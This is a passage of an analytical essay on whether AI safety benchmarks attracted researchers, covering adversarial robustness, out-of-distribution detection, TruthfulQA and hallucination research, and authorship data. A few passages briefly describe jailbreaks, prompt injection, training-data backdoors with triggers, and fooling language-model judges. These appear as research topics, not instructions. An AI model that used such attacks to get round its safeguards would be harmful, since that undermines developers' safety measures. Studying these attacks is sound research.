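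*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) started from 612,495 papers posted over ten years and used a simple classifier to find just over 10,000 related to adversarial examples. A language model then picked out 1,652 of these, about one in six, that might propose a defence. Defences make up 45% of the papers in Zhang's sample, so many of the 10,000, and of the papers in the large totals, may only touch on adversarial examples or use them for some other purpose.

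### The growth set against the dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Early papers on fooling spam filters and on whether machine learning can be secure |
| 2013–2015 | Papers showing that tiny changes to images fool neural networks |
| About 2015 | Slow growth begins |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* |
| October 2016 | CleverHans, a shared library of attacks and defences |
| 2017 | Foolbox, a toolbox for benchmarking robustness |
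| About 2017 | Rapid growth begins |
| 2020 | AutoAttack, a standard evaluation, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard |
| September 2021 | *Unsolved Problems* |

The two most cited papers in CSET's robustness clusters are among the first to describe adversarial examples in neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the discovery in "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks". Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy then proposed an explanation in a paper that had more than 6,000 citations by the time Toner and Acharya wrote. The number of robustness papers began to grow slowly at about the time of this second paper, before either safety agenda, so the agendas did not start that growth.

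The surprising discovery of 2013 seems a better explanation than *Concrete Problems* for the faster growth from 2017. The spread of neural networks into driving, face recognition and other uses where an error could be dangerous seems to have helped. *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016 and might also have contributed, but adversarial examples were not among its five problems, and the paper ended up in a different citation cluster. Safe exploration was one of the five, and CSET's map shows no comparable boom in it.

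Shared tools also appeared at about the time the field was growing. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) described software that anyone could use to run the known attacks. Its stated purpose, as quoted in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023), was "constructing attacks, building defences, and benchmarking both". The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also lists Foolbox, whose main aim was benchmarking. These tools made it much easier to enter the field, but they may equally have been a result of its growth, since people tend to write shared software once they have enough colleagues to share it with.

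People who cite adversarial robustness as a success for benchmarks usually mean the RobustBench leaderboard, which appeared in 2020, about three years after the rapid growth began. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks so that researchers can test every defence in the same way. Lorenz (2024), who keeps another list of adversarial papers, dates it to 2020 as well. If these two had drawn in a new wave of researchers, output should have risen faster than the field after 2020, but the rough totals since 2021 don't show that.

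The dates do not rule out a weaker version of the claim, because researchers had a usable score long before they had a leaderboard. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes early work that already had a fixed limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, and a plain accuracy score. The test set could be MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), which most machine learning researchers already had on their computers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) found that even at general machine learning conferences, most papers on adversarial attacks and defences used image models as their test case.

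A convenient score may therefore have helped attract machine learning researchers to adversarial robustness from the start. But the score came from ordinary image classification, and nobody designed it to recruit people into safety. Advocates of safety benchmarks could cite adversarial robustness as a precedent in 2021, though its growth up to then cannot be attributed to their strategy.

### How much of it is computer security

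Computer security researchers were studying attacks on machine learning before neural networks became popular. Biggio and Roli's history of the subject, *Wild Patterns* (2017), is subtitled "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning", which puts the beginning in about 2007. Its examples of early targets include spam filters and malware detectors. It presents the later work on images as one of two "apparently-different lines of work" on the same problem. On this account, the neural network researchers of 2014 joined an existing subject, though CSET's clusters suggest that the subject was small or that its papers are in other clusters.

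Since then, most of the papers have appeared outside security. Apruzzese (2023) reports that the four leading security conferences accepted 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 (5.7%) dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Over roughly the same period, Akhtar and colleagues found more than 400 such papers at six leading conferences in computer vision and machine learning.

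Zhang's sample has a similar balance, with 279 papers from security venues (24%) and 629 from AI venues (54%); the rest were preprints or appeared elsewhere. The 16 overviews that supplied the sample came from security and privacy conferences, so they may cite security papers more than most papers would. The balance varies by topic. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects adversarial robustness, traced 64 of its 77 papers (83%) to machine learning venues, including 25 to NeurIPS. In the review of attacks on tabular data, security and machine learning venues each had 14 papers.

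A reasonable guess is that security venues published a fifth to a quarter of the papers overall. The share written by security researchers is probably larger, because they also publish at machine learning conferences. Carlini described himself as "a computer security person" in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and he has worked on adversarial examples at Google alongside machine learning researchers. The CleverHans report had a similar mixture among its 26 authors, who came from Google Brain, the security company Symantec and a range of universities.

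A security researcher who moves from malware to neural networks may count as an entrant to AI safety, but she is weak evidence that benchmarks drew researchers in. Her job was already to find weaknesses in widely used systems, so she had a reason to study neural networks even without a benchmark.

The two communities also seem to favour different kinds of paper. At security venues, Zhang counted 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper. At AI venues the ratio was 1.12, and at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR defences were slightly more common than attacks. Leaderboards such as RobustBench rank defences, so if scores did attract people, they probably drew them more often to work on defences. Computer vision conferences do not fit this pattern. They have long experience of benchmarks, yet in Zhang's sample attack papers outnumber defence papers 4.6 to 1 at CVPR, the best known of them, and by a higher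 ratio at two others.

### What now counts as an adversarial paper

Carlini started his list to collect papers on adversarial examples in the usual sense, but its continuation covers much more. The August 2026 entries include papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to produce something its developers trained it to refuse) and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in a web page or document that a model will read). Others cover backdoors, where an attacker tampers with training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular trigger.

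Judging by their titles, nearly all of the 20 highest-scoring papers for that month concern the older problem of evading a model or making it robust. The newer topics become common further down. Papers scoring between 40% and 90% include work on jailbreaking video generators, poisoning the documents that chatbots search for answers, and injecting prompts through a piece of paper held up to a robot. A few papers seem to belong to other fields. One, on hiding which websites people visit through the Tor privacy network, scored 89%.

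Waseda University reports that its classifier scored 99.8% on the same measure commonly used for OOD detectors. This means it almost always rates a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it, but we can't tell from the score how many of the papers above the 40% line are about adversarial examples. The classifier also learned from all of Carlini's list, so it selects papers as broadly as the list did by 2025.

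The field has shifted towards language models, as Rando and colleagues describe, and their six case studies include jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning and backdoors. Many of the researchers are presumably the same, and an attack on a chatbot has something in common with an attack on an image classifier. But counting this new work under the old name "adversarial example" is also relabelling, the reverse of the kind that worries sceptics of safety statistics. It can make a topic that may have stopped growing appear to grow.

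The size of this effect is unknown, but it could change the answer on growth. If, say, a third of the 2,806 recent papers were about jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection, about 1,900 would be left, and output on the original problem would have grown more slowly than machine learning as a whole since 2021. The tracker of safety papers may also classify some of the same jailbreak papers as red-teaming or safeguards, so the same shift towards jailbreak research could add to the growth in both counts.

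### What the papers achieved

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, wrote in February 2025 that after a decade of work, even the "toy" problem of small changes to an image's pixels remained largely unsolved, and that many papers still tested their defences badly.

Complaints about bad tests went back to at least 2019, when *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues) reported that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. By 2025, more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences had failed under later analysis, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues). In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated the problem on a defence that had just appeared at a leading security conference. The attack used to test the defence had made the model more accurate, when it should have made it less accurate.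 Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to about 5%.

AutoAttack's 2020 re-test of earlier defences on CIFAR-10 suggested that the best accuracy under attack had been improving steadily, which Carlini had found encouraging. Over the next four years the best scores levelled off, even though the field now had a standard evaluation and leaderboard and produced thousands more papers.

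Some of those papers were also very similar. While building *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. The differences mattered for training but not for attacking the defence. After removing such near-duplicates and papers without public code, they had 211 defences left from 1,652 candidates, and they could get the code to run for only 46 papers. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they are not evidence that the methods were wrong. The many variants fit Koch and Peterson's account of researchers who make safe, incremental improvements to proven methods.

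Rando and colleagues expect language models to be harder still. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, and that model can also be fooled. They have not agreed on a limit to what an attacker may type. Companies also update their models without announcement, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress.

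Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that small pixel changes were always an artificial problem, and the field is now struggling because it has turned to real ones. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones, and most models will still produce harmful output for a determined attacker.

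They still recommend narrow problems with a clear score for papers that aim at scientific understanding, since researchers can then compare methods properly and build on earlier results. They make an exception for work on the security of real systems, where showing that an attack causes obvious harm can be useful even if nobody can measure the harm precisely.

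## Out-of-distribution detection and truthfulness: new research or older work renamed

The term "OOD detection" dates from about 2017, and papers that use it have multiplied since. A search for the term will find few earlier papers, however much work researchers had already done on the same problem, so it is easy to mistake the new name for a new subject. Similarly, people were checking machine-written text for false statements before TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, but they usually called the problem factuality, faithfulness or hallucination.

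### Earlier work on unfamiliar inputs

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in anomalies to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that seems to deviate markedly from the rest of its sample. The idea now covers several lines of research. In outlier detection, the system receives a whole dataset and picks out the odd members, for example to remove mislabelled pictures. In anomaly detection, it first learns what normal items look like and then checks new ones. The most popular academic benchmark for this, MVTec-AD, provides photographs of undamaged products for training and tests whether the system can spot scratches and other defects. Novelty detection is nearly the same, but researchers want to keep the unfamiliar item and learn from it, as in planetary exploration.

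Other researchers gave classifiers the option of declining to answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions early work of this kind on simple models. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, then answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier's best guess is right. The classifier should therefore decline whenever *p* < 1 − *c*. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of that for a mistake, it should answer only when its best guess has at least a 90% chance of being right.

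Open-set recognition is the task most similar to OOD detection. A system is trained on some of the categories in a dataset, such as six of the ten digits, and then tested on all ten. It must identify the six it was trained on and reject the other four. OpenMax, an early deep learning method for this task, appeared at the CVPR conference in 2016, a few months before the paper that OOD researchers usually treat as their starting point.

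### The 2016 baseline

In that paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed about the simplest detector possible. A neural network classifier gives each class *k* a raw score *z*ₖ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The detector flags an input if the largest of these probabilities falls below a threshold. This is the old rule for declining to answer, applied to inputs for which none of the available answers is right.

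It isn't obvious that this should work, since neural networks often assign high probabilities to meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the probability ranked inputs fairly well despite being a misleading measure of confidence.

Their main metric, the AUROC, is the usual probability of ranking a familiar and an unfamiliar input correctly (50% by guessing).

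| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 85% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Newsgroup posts on 15 subjects | Posts on five other subjects | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% |

The AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are very rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar.

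Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper has many of the features that Hendrycks later recommended for attracting researchers. It used existing datasets, specified the metrics and left obvious room for improvement. It also showed that the baseline could be beaten, by including a more elaborate detector that raised the average AUROC on a set of speech tests from 80% to 97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that they hoped others would take up the tasks and do better.

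Eight months later, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap between a network's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The paper cites the baseline and quickly improved on its score on the same task, as one would expect if the baseline was drawing people in.

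Safety was a motive from the start, as Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* and described estimating a model's errors as "of great concern to AI Safety", though their example was a medical diagnosis system that fails to ask for help. They also called the tasks "underexplored". Their reference list includes older work on confidence in speech recognition, but nothing on outlier detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition or classifiers that decline to answer.

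That omission counts against simple relabelling, since relabelled work would still cite the old literature. The work looks more like a partial rediscovery. The problem was old, but Hendrycks and Gimpel approached it from neural network classification, and the researchers who followed them could have been new to it.

Hendrycks treated the older literature differently in his next major robustness benchmark, ImageNet-C, which he and Dietterich presented as a better test for an existing subject. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote that it "standardizes and expands the corruption robustness topic". ImageNet-C applies 75 common visual corruptions, such as blur and noise, to ordinary photographs. The classifier should still name the object correctly, whereas an OOD detector should refuse to name an object it has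 never learned. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet, a later and better image classifier.

### One problem under several names

By 2021, researchers were trying to sort out the overlap in two surveys. Yang and colleagues distinguish the neighbouring tasks by four questions: what kind of change the system should detect, whether the familiar data has one category or several, whether the system must also classify familiar items, and whether it sees all the data at once. For ordinary image classification, all four answers are the same for OOD detection and open-set recognition, and they conclude that the two are "in fact tackling the same problem".

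Most of the remaining difference is in how researchers build their tests. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten categories of photograph. An open-set researcher trains a model on six of them and treats the other four as unknown, while an OOD researcher trains on all ten and uses images from another dataset as the unknowns. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra data, because they want theoretical guarantees, whereas OOD researchers often train a detector on sample outliers.

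Yet the communities worked largely apart. Salehi and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, give the example of training with sample outliers, which appeared as "outlier exposure" in one field, "background modeling" in another and a form of semi-supervised anomaly detection in a third. Each field treated it as new. Work under the older names evidently continued after the new name appeared, since their list of 24 notable deep learning methods from 2016 to 2021 has nine from OOD detection, eight from novelty detection and seven from open-set recognition.

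*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put these methods into one software package so that researchers could compare them. It included nine benchmarks and 35 methods, 13 of them from outside OOD detection. Methods for open-set recognition worked on the OOD tests without modification, and methods for anomaly detection worked once the category labels were ignored. Hendrycks was again a co-author.

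OpenOOD was a response to a field that was already active. It criticized some papers for reporting results only on datasets where their method did well, and noted that scores on some tests had passed 99%. It also removed 1,207 images from one test of unfamiliar images because they belonged to CIFAR-10's categories. Like RobustBench in adversarial robustness, this shared evaluation came several years after the growth began, so it can't have caused that growth, though the simpler score from 2016 might have.

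Low computing requirements may have mattered as much as the score. Of the 22 OOD methods in the first version of OpenOOD, 12 run on an already trained classifier, so a student with one ordinary computer could try out such an idea in an afternoon or so. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) covers larger datasets and adds a test that combines OOD detection with the ImageNet-C problem. In this test, a system should accept familiar objects in an unfamiliar style and still reject unknown objects.

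The boundary with open-set recognition then more or less disappeared. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted papers at leading venues that applied vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, to each of the old tasks.

| Task | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
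| OOD detection | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Anomaly detection for visible defects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Anomaly or novelty detection for unknown categories | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Open-set recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are small, and one 2024 paper appears in two rows. But the last row shows that researchers were still working on the open-set problem and had moved its way of splitting datasets into OOD detection, where it became the "hard" version of the task. This relabelling added to the apparent growth of OOD detection. The researchers worked in neighbouring technical fields, and there is no sign that they relabelled their work to make it sound more like safety.

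Miyai and colleagues also describe a change in what "OOD detection" means. CLIP, the usual vision-language model, was trained on such a wide range of images that few pictures are truly unlike its training data. Researchers now call an image out-of-distribution if it doesn't belong to any category the user lists. Papers on OOD detection from 2017 and 2024 may therefore concern rather different problems.

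Some researchers seem to have left once benchmark scores had little room to improve. Miyai and colleagues attribute the inactivity in one kind of novelty detection partly to scores of around 99% on the common datasets, and they suggest that harder datasets might revive the research. This supports the view that researchers follow benchmarks, but it also means that a benchmark may hold their attention only while scores can still improve.

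Anomaly detection continued to grow under its own name. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (2021) covers 128 studies from 2017 to early 2020 that used this one technique. The number of studies rose each year, and they appeared in 108 venues. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) reports a marked increase in major surveys of the field since 2018. So interest in unfamiliar data was rising during the same years in areas of research where the safety benchmarks had little obvious influence.

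The largest count for OOD detection comes from *GradPCA* (2025), which reports more than 15,000 publications since 2021 that mention the term. That is slightly more than the total number of papers in Carlini's list on adversarial examples as of 2025. But a paper can mention the term without working on the problem, and *GradPCA* gives no yearly breakdown and no count of papers that used "open-set" or "novelty" instead. The figure shows that the term is popular, but it is weak evidence of how many people took up the problem.

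Classification systems also differ on the label. ETO counts OOD detection as AI safety research, but Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile built from the open database OpenAlex, lists six of Hendrycks's papers under "Anomaly Detection Techniques and Applications". A count of safety papers could therefore include or omit the same work, depending on the database.

### From fact-checking to TruthfulQA

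*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) acknowledges a good deal of earlier work. Fact-checking datasets such as FEVER (2018) test whether a system can tell if the evidence supports a claim. Research on faithful summaries, including a 2020 paper by Joshua Maynez and colleagues, examines whether machine-written summaries contain things that the original article does not. Datasets of trivia questions reward correct, and therefore true, answers.

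TruthfulQA overlaps with all of these but measures something else. A fact-checker judges an existing statement, whereas TruthfulQA scores the statements a model produces. A summary can be faithful to an article and still be false if the article is wrong. Trivia questions mostly reveal what a model failed to learn, while Lin and colleagues wanted to catch "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model has learned to give because people often write them.

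Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on GPT-3 (OpenAI's largest language model at the time) and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. Each question has true and false reference answers, with a source for the true ones.

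In the main task, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by saying "No comment" every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. GPT-3 with its most helpful prompt answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%.

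The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version. A question's score is the probability the model gives to the true reference answers, divided by the probability it gives to all the reference answers, true and false. To reduce the need for human judges, Lin and colleagues trained a smaller version of GPT-3 to label answers true or false. Its labels matched human judgments 90% to 96% of the time.

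Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. The biggest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. To check that odd phrasing was not the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. This makes it fairly likely that the original questions detected misconceptions the models had learned, and it is the best reason to regard TruthfulQA as more than fact-checking renamed.

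TruthfulQA's stated motives concern both safety and usefulness. Lin and colleagues worried that models would mislead users by accident, that people would avoid using them for medical or legal advice, and that others would use them for disinformation. They also presented imitative falsehoods as an example of misalignment, since training a model to imitate web text does not directly reward telling the truth. A researcher could accept the first three concerns and ignore the one about misalignment.

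### The growth of hallucination research

Since 2022, research on false output from language models has grown greatly, mostly under the name "hallucination". *LLLMs* (2025) searched 250,000 papers from arXiv and computational linguistics venues and found 14,648 on the limitations of large language models. Hallucination was the third most studied limitation, after reasoning and generalisation. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers about language models rose more than fivefold at the linguistics venues and nearly eightfold on arXiv. Work on limitations grew even faster, to over 30% of the language model papers.

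The timing fits the chatbot boom better than it fits TruthfulQA, although the two are hard to separate. Hallucinations in computer code, where a model might call a function that doesn't exist, are a useful comparison because TruthfulQA has no questions about them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found five papers on the subject from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 13 from the first half of 2025. It also counted surveys of hallucination in ordinary text, which peaked at 12 in 2024. Code hallucination is a tiny field, but it grew quickly without help from TruthfulQA, presumably because programmers had started using the models.

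The vocabulary also suggests a focus on product quality. The search terms listed in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) include "factual inconsistency" and "reliability of large language models", but not "honesty" or "truthfulness". The conference tracker's makers also put truthfulness and reliability in a separate category from safety. Many of these researchers seem to be continuing older work on factual accuracy with newer models, and people who worked on faithful summaries in 2020 would not have needed a safety benchmark to interest them in chatbots.

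### Who cites the benchmarks, and for what

Raw citation totals are a poor guide here. In December 2025 the search engine Scinapse listed 138 citations for the conference version of the TruthfulQA paper by Lin and colleagues. That is implausibly low for a paper that the service Paper Digest ranked in March 2026 as the most influential from the 2022 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The total probably leaves out most citations of the preprint. In May 2026 Rankless credited Hendrycks with about 15,100 citations across 104 papers, but with only 625 across the 12 papers that it indexed under a stricter rule. Rankings at least compare papers counted in the same way, and Paper Digest also ranked the ImageNet-C paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich sixth among papers from ICLR 2019.

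TruthfulQA's popularity is odd given the Center for AI Safety's later advice on benchmarks. It has 817 questions, while Hendrycks and Woodside recommended at least a few thousand, and its main task relies on human judges, which they advised against. It matched their advice in one respect, since existing models scored badly on it.

Many of TruthfulQA's citations come from people who only wanted to score a model. According to *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, TruthfulQA often appears in the technical papers that accompany new language models. The practice began almost at once, and Lin and colleagues' appendix has results for four newer systems, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT. *HalluLens* also warns that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. Developers presumably keep reporting the score partly because their competitors do.

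Thirteen works that use *TruthfulQA* give a rough idea of the mixture. Seven are technical papers on models (the four in the appendix and three that *HalluLens* cites as examples). *HalluLens* itself is another, and it does study the problem. Four more come from a catalogue of 27 papers that use the benchmark. Judging by their titles, one is about the causes of hallucination, one corrects errors in systems that look up documents, and one presents a general technique for steering a model's output. The fourth, MechELK, tries to extract what a model knows but may not say, a problem that comes directly from alignment research.

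The thirteenth is *TriEval* (2026), which describes a cheap way to check models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. It used only the first 60 questions. All three models correctly answered its sample question, which asks what CERN did in 2012. The wrong options include launching the first satellite and achieving nuclear fusion. Few people believe CERN did either, so the question in this form tests general knowledge more than resistance to a popular myth.

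Four or five of the thirteen papers study false answers or hidden knowledge, depending on whether *TriEval* is counted, and only MechELK is obviously connected to the safety community's concerns. The selection is not random, and the proportions could easily differ in a larger sample. Still, a paper can report a TruthfulQA score without being about truthfulness, let alone safety.

By contrast, of six works that cite the OOD baseline, five study OOD detection itself (the ODIN paper, the two surveys from 2021, OpenOOD and *GradPCA*). The sixth is the ImageNet-C paper. The ODIN paper gives reliability in real use as its motive, and the others all mention safety. This is mostly safety in the engineer's sense, such as when a self-driving car should hand control to the driver because it has met something it has never seen. Hendrycks co-wrote three of the six, which biases the sample towards safety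 language.

Even when researchers sincerely aim at safety, a better score on a safety benchmark may only reflect a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, a study from the Center for AI Safety with Hendrycks as last author. They summarised the results of 26 chat models on a range of capability tests as one number per model, then checked whether models that ranked high on this number also ranked high on safety tests. For MT-Bench, which is meant to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. Capability tests correlate with one another at only 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. When the correlation is this high, it is hard to tell safety progress from ordinary model improvement, and researchers can present the second as the first. TruthfulQA scores may now have the same problem,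 since a company that trains a generally more capable and obedient assistant may raise its score without anyone having worked on truthfulness. The benchmark seemed safe from this in 2021 because bigger models did worse, but those models were trained mainly to imitate text, and the newer systems in Lin and colleagues' appendix already did better.

Some safety researchers think relabelling is useful. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and placed only five in a category for well-documented problems that safety evaluations tend to overlook, such as OOD detection and distribution shift. They recommend "reframing" known machine learning problems as safety concerns to encourage stricter standards and oversight. That may well be good advice, but following it would inflate counts of safety papers.

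## Who writes the papers and whose work they cite

Whether benchmarks drew researchers into AI safety depends on who wrote the papers and what those people had worked on before. A new paper on OOD detection may be by someone who was classifying images last year or by someone who has studied outliers since 2005, and counting papers doesn't distinguish the two. Most of the available evidence is about who employed or funded the authors, which is easier to observe.

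### Papers with and without a tie to the safety ecosystem

The conference tracker's makers listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They searched for these names on the first page and in the acknowledgements of every safety paper whose full text they could get. A language model then checked each match to separate authors' employers and funders from organisations that a paper only mentioned. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed tie to a name on the list.

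Of the 9 safety papers in 2019, 5 (56%) had such a tie, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with retrievable texts in 2026. The ecosystem was producing far more papers, but the tracker's makers conclude that the growth in safety papers comes mostly from researchers outside it.

Papers without a detected tie rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for 85% of the increase in papers. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of the ties to organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share of papers with a tie only to 17% or 18%. For the share to have stayed at 56%, they would have had to miss more than 70% of the real ties in 2026. They chose the list of organisations and must have left some out, but probably not enough to miss that many ties.

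The size of the decline is less certain, because nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage. If the makers applied the same standard throughout, the totals imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,330 papers from 2019 to 2025, or about a third, had a tie. Most of those papers date from 2024 and 2025, so the share seems to have fallen by around half in a single year, which is surprisingly fast. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the 2026 files, for example if the available versions did not yet include acknowledgements.

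A bigger difficulty is that papers from outside the ecosystem aren't necessarily by researchers recruited from mainstream machine learning. A paper without a tie could come from an image classification researcher who has just taken up safety, which is what advocates of benchmarks hoped for. It could equally come from a robustness researcher with ten years' experience, a doctoral student with no earlier record, or someone who once attended a safety training programme and now lists only a university. The tracker covers only ties shown on the paper itself, so it can't be used to check whether the authors had one before.

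Papers with a tie are just as mixed. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, led 48 of them, more than any other organisation. Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, came second with 46, but it does much research unrelated to safety, and the makers say their classifier named it as the lead too often. Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had at least one author on 107, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. One author from any of these companies is enough for a tie, even if ten co-authors are from universities.

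Funding makes it even harder to separate papers with ties to the safety ecosystem from those without. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of safety research, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next funder appears in 10. If a professor with no earlier connection to safety accepts an Open Philanthropy grant and switches to safety research, she is a new recruit, but the tracker counts her paper as the ecosystem's. Some of the papers with ties may therefore come from new recruits, and funding is as plausible a reason for their move as a benchmark.

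The ecosystem also publishes much of its work outside conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, for avoiding the usual venues. Some said everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, and others said they did not know how to write machine learning papers. Conference papers therefore understate the ecosystem's share of safety research as a whole. This has little effect on a count of mainstream researchers, who do submit to conferences, but the 16% applies only to ICLR and ICML, the two conferences in the 2026 data.

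### Dedicated staff and academics nearby

A headcount gives a rough check on the tracker. One estimate put the technical safety workforce at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022, and its compiler raised the figure to about 600 in a 2025 update. About 500 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters in 2025.

Over the same three years, safety papers in the tracker rose from 48 to 744. A workforce that doubled could have produced that increase only if each person wrote nearly eight times as many conference papers. Some people may have moved from blog posts to conferences, but an eightfold increase per person seems unlikely, so most of the extra papers were probably written by people outside the headcount. This is consistent with what the tracker's makers say.

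The headcount covers 70 organisations and research groups, including companies' safety teams and several university laboratories. It lists Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with ten people and a starting date of 2020. Li co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced ODIN, the early improvement on the OOD detection baseline. The headcount includes her group in the dedicated safety workforce, but she could also be classed as a machine learning researcher who had worked on OOD detection almost from the beginning.

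A reader of the 2025 estimate objected that it counts people at safety organisations, not everyone who works on safety. Many academics do relevant research without calling themselves safety researchers. The compiler agreed, and said the estimate would omit, for example, a researcher who divides her time between evaluating language models and developing alignment methods.

An earlier estimate, from 2020, tried to measure exactly this omitted group. It argued that academics in neighbouring areas were already contributing to long-term AI safety on at least the same scale as the dedicated field, although few of them had that aim. It started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that was relevant:

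relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of AI work meant to improve capabilities, and *S* is the share meant to improve short-term safety. *CS* is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, as research on robustness often does. *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that would also help control a very advanced system.

If, to use invented numbers, *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or about 585 of 90,000 people. The estimate assumed that this work was worth a fifth as much as the same amount of work aimed directly at the problem, so the 585 people would count as about 117. For comparison, 94 people had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, and about 37 of them worked on the subject full-time.

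The result depends heavily on *SL*, which multiplies both terms. If only 1% of short-term safety work will help with advanced systems, the total is one-tenth as large. The estimate's author warned readers not to trust the model's averages and offered the estimate as a lower bound that left out industry and every field except computer science.

| | Headcount, 2022 and 2025 | Estimate of adjacent work, 2020 |
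|---|---|---|
| People covered | Staff of listed safety organisations and groups | Academic computer scientists working on AI |
| What it measures | Full-time equivalents | Relevant work, discounted by 80% |
| Result | About 300 technical staff, then about 600 | At least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field |
| Main weakness | Misses people without a safety label | Rests on guessed percentages |

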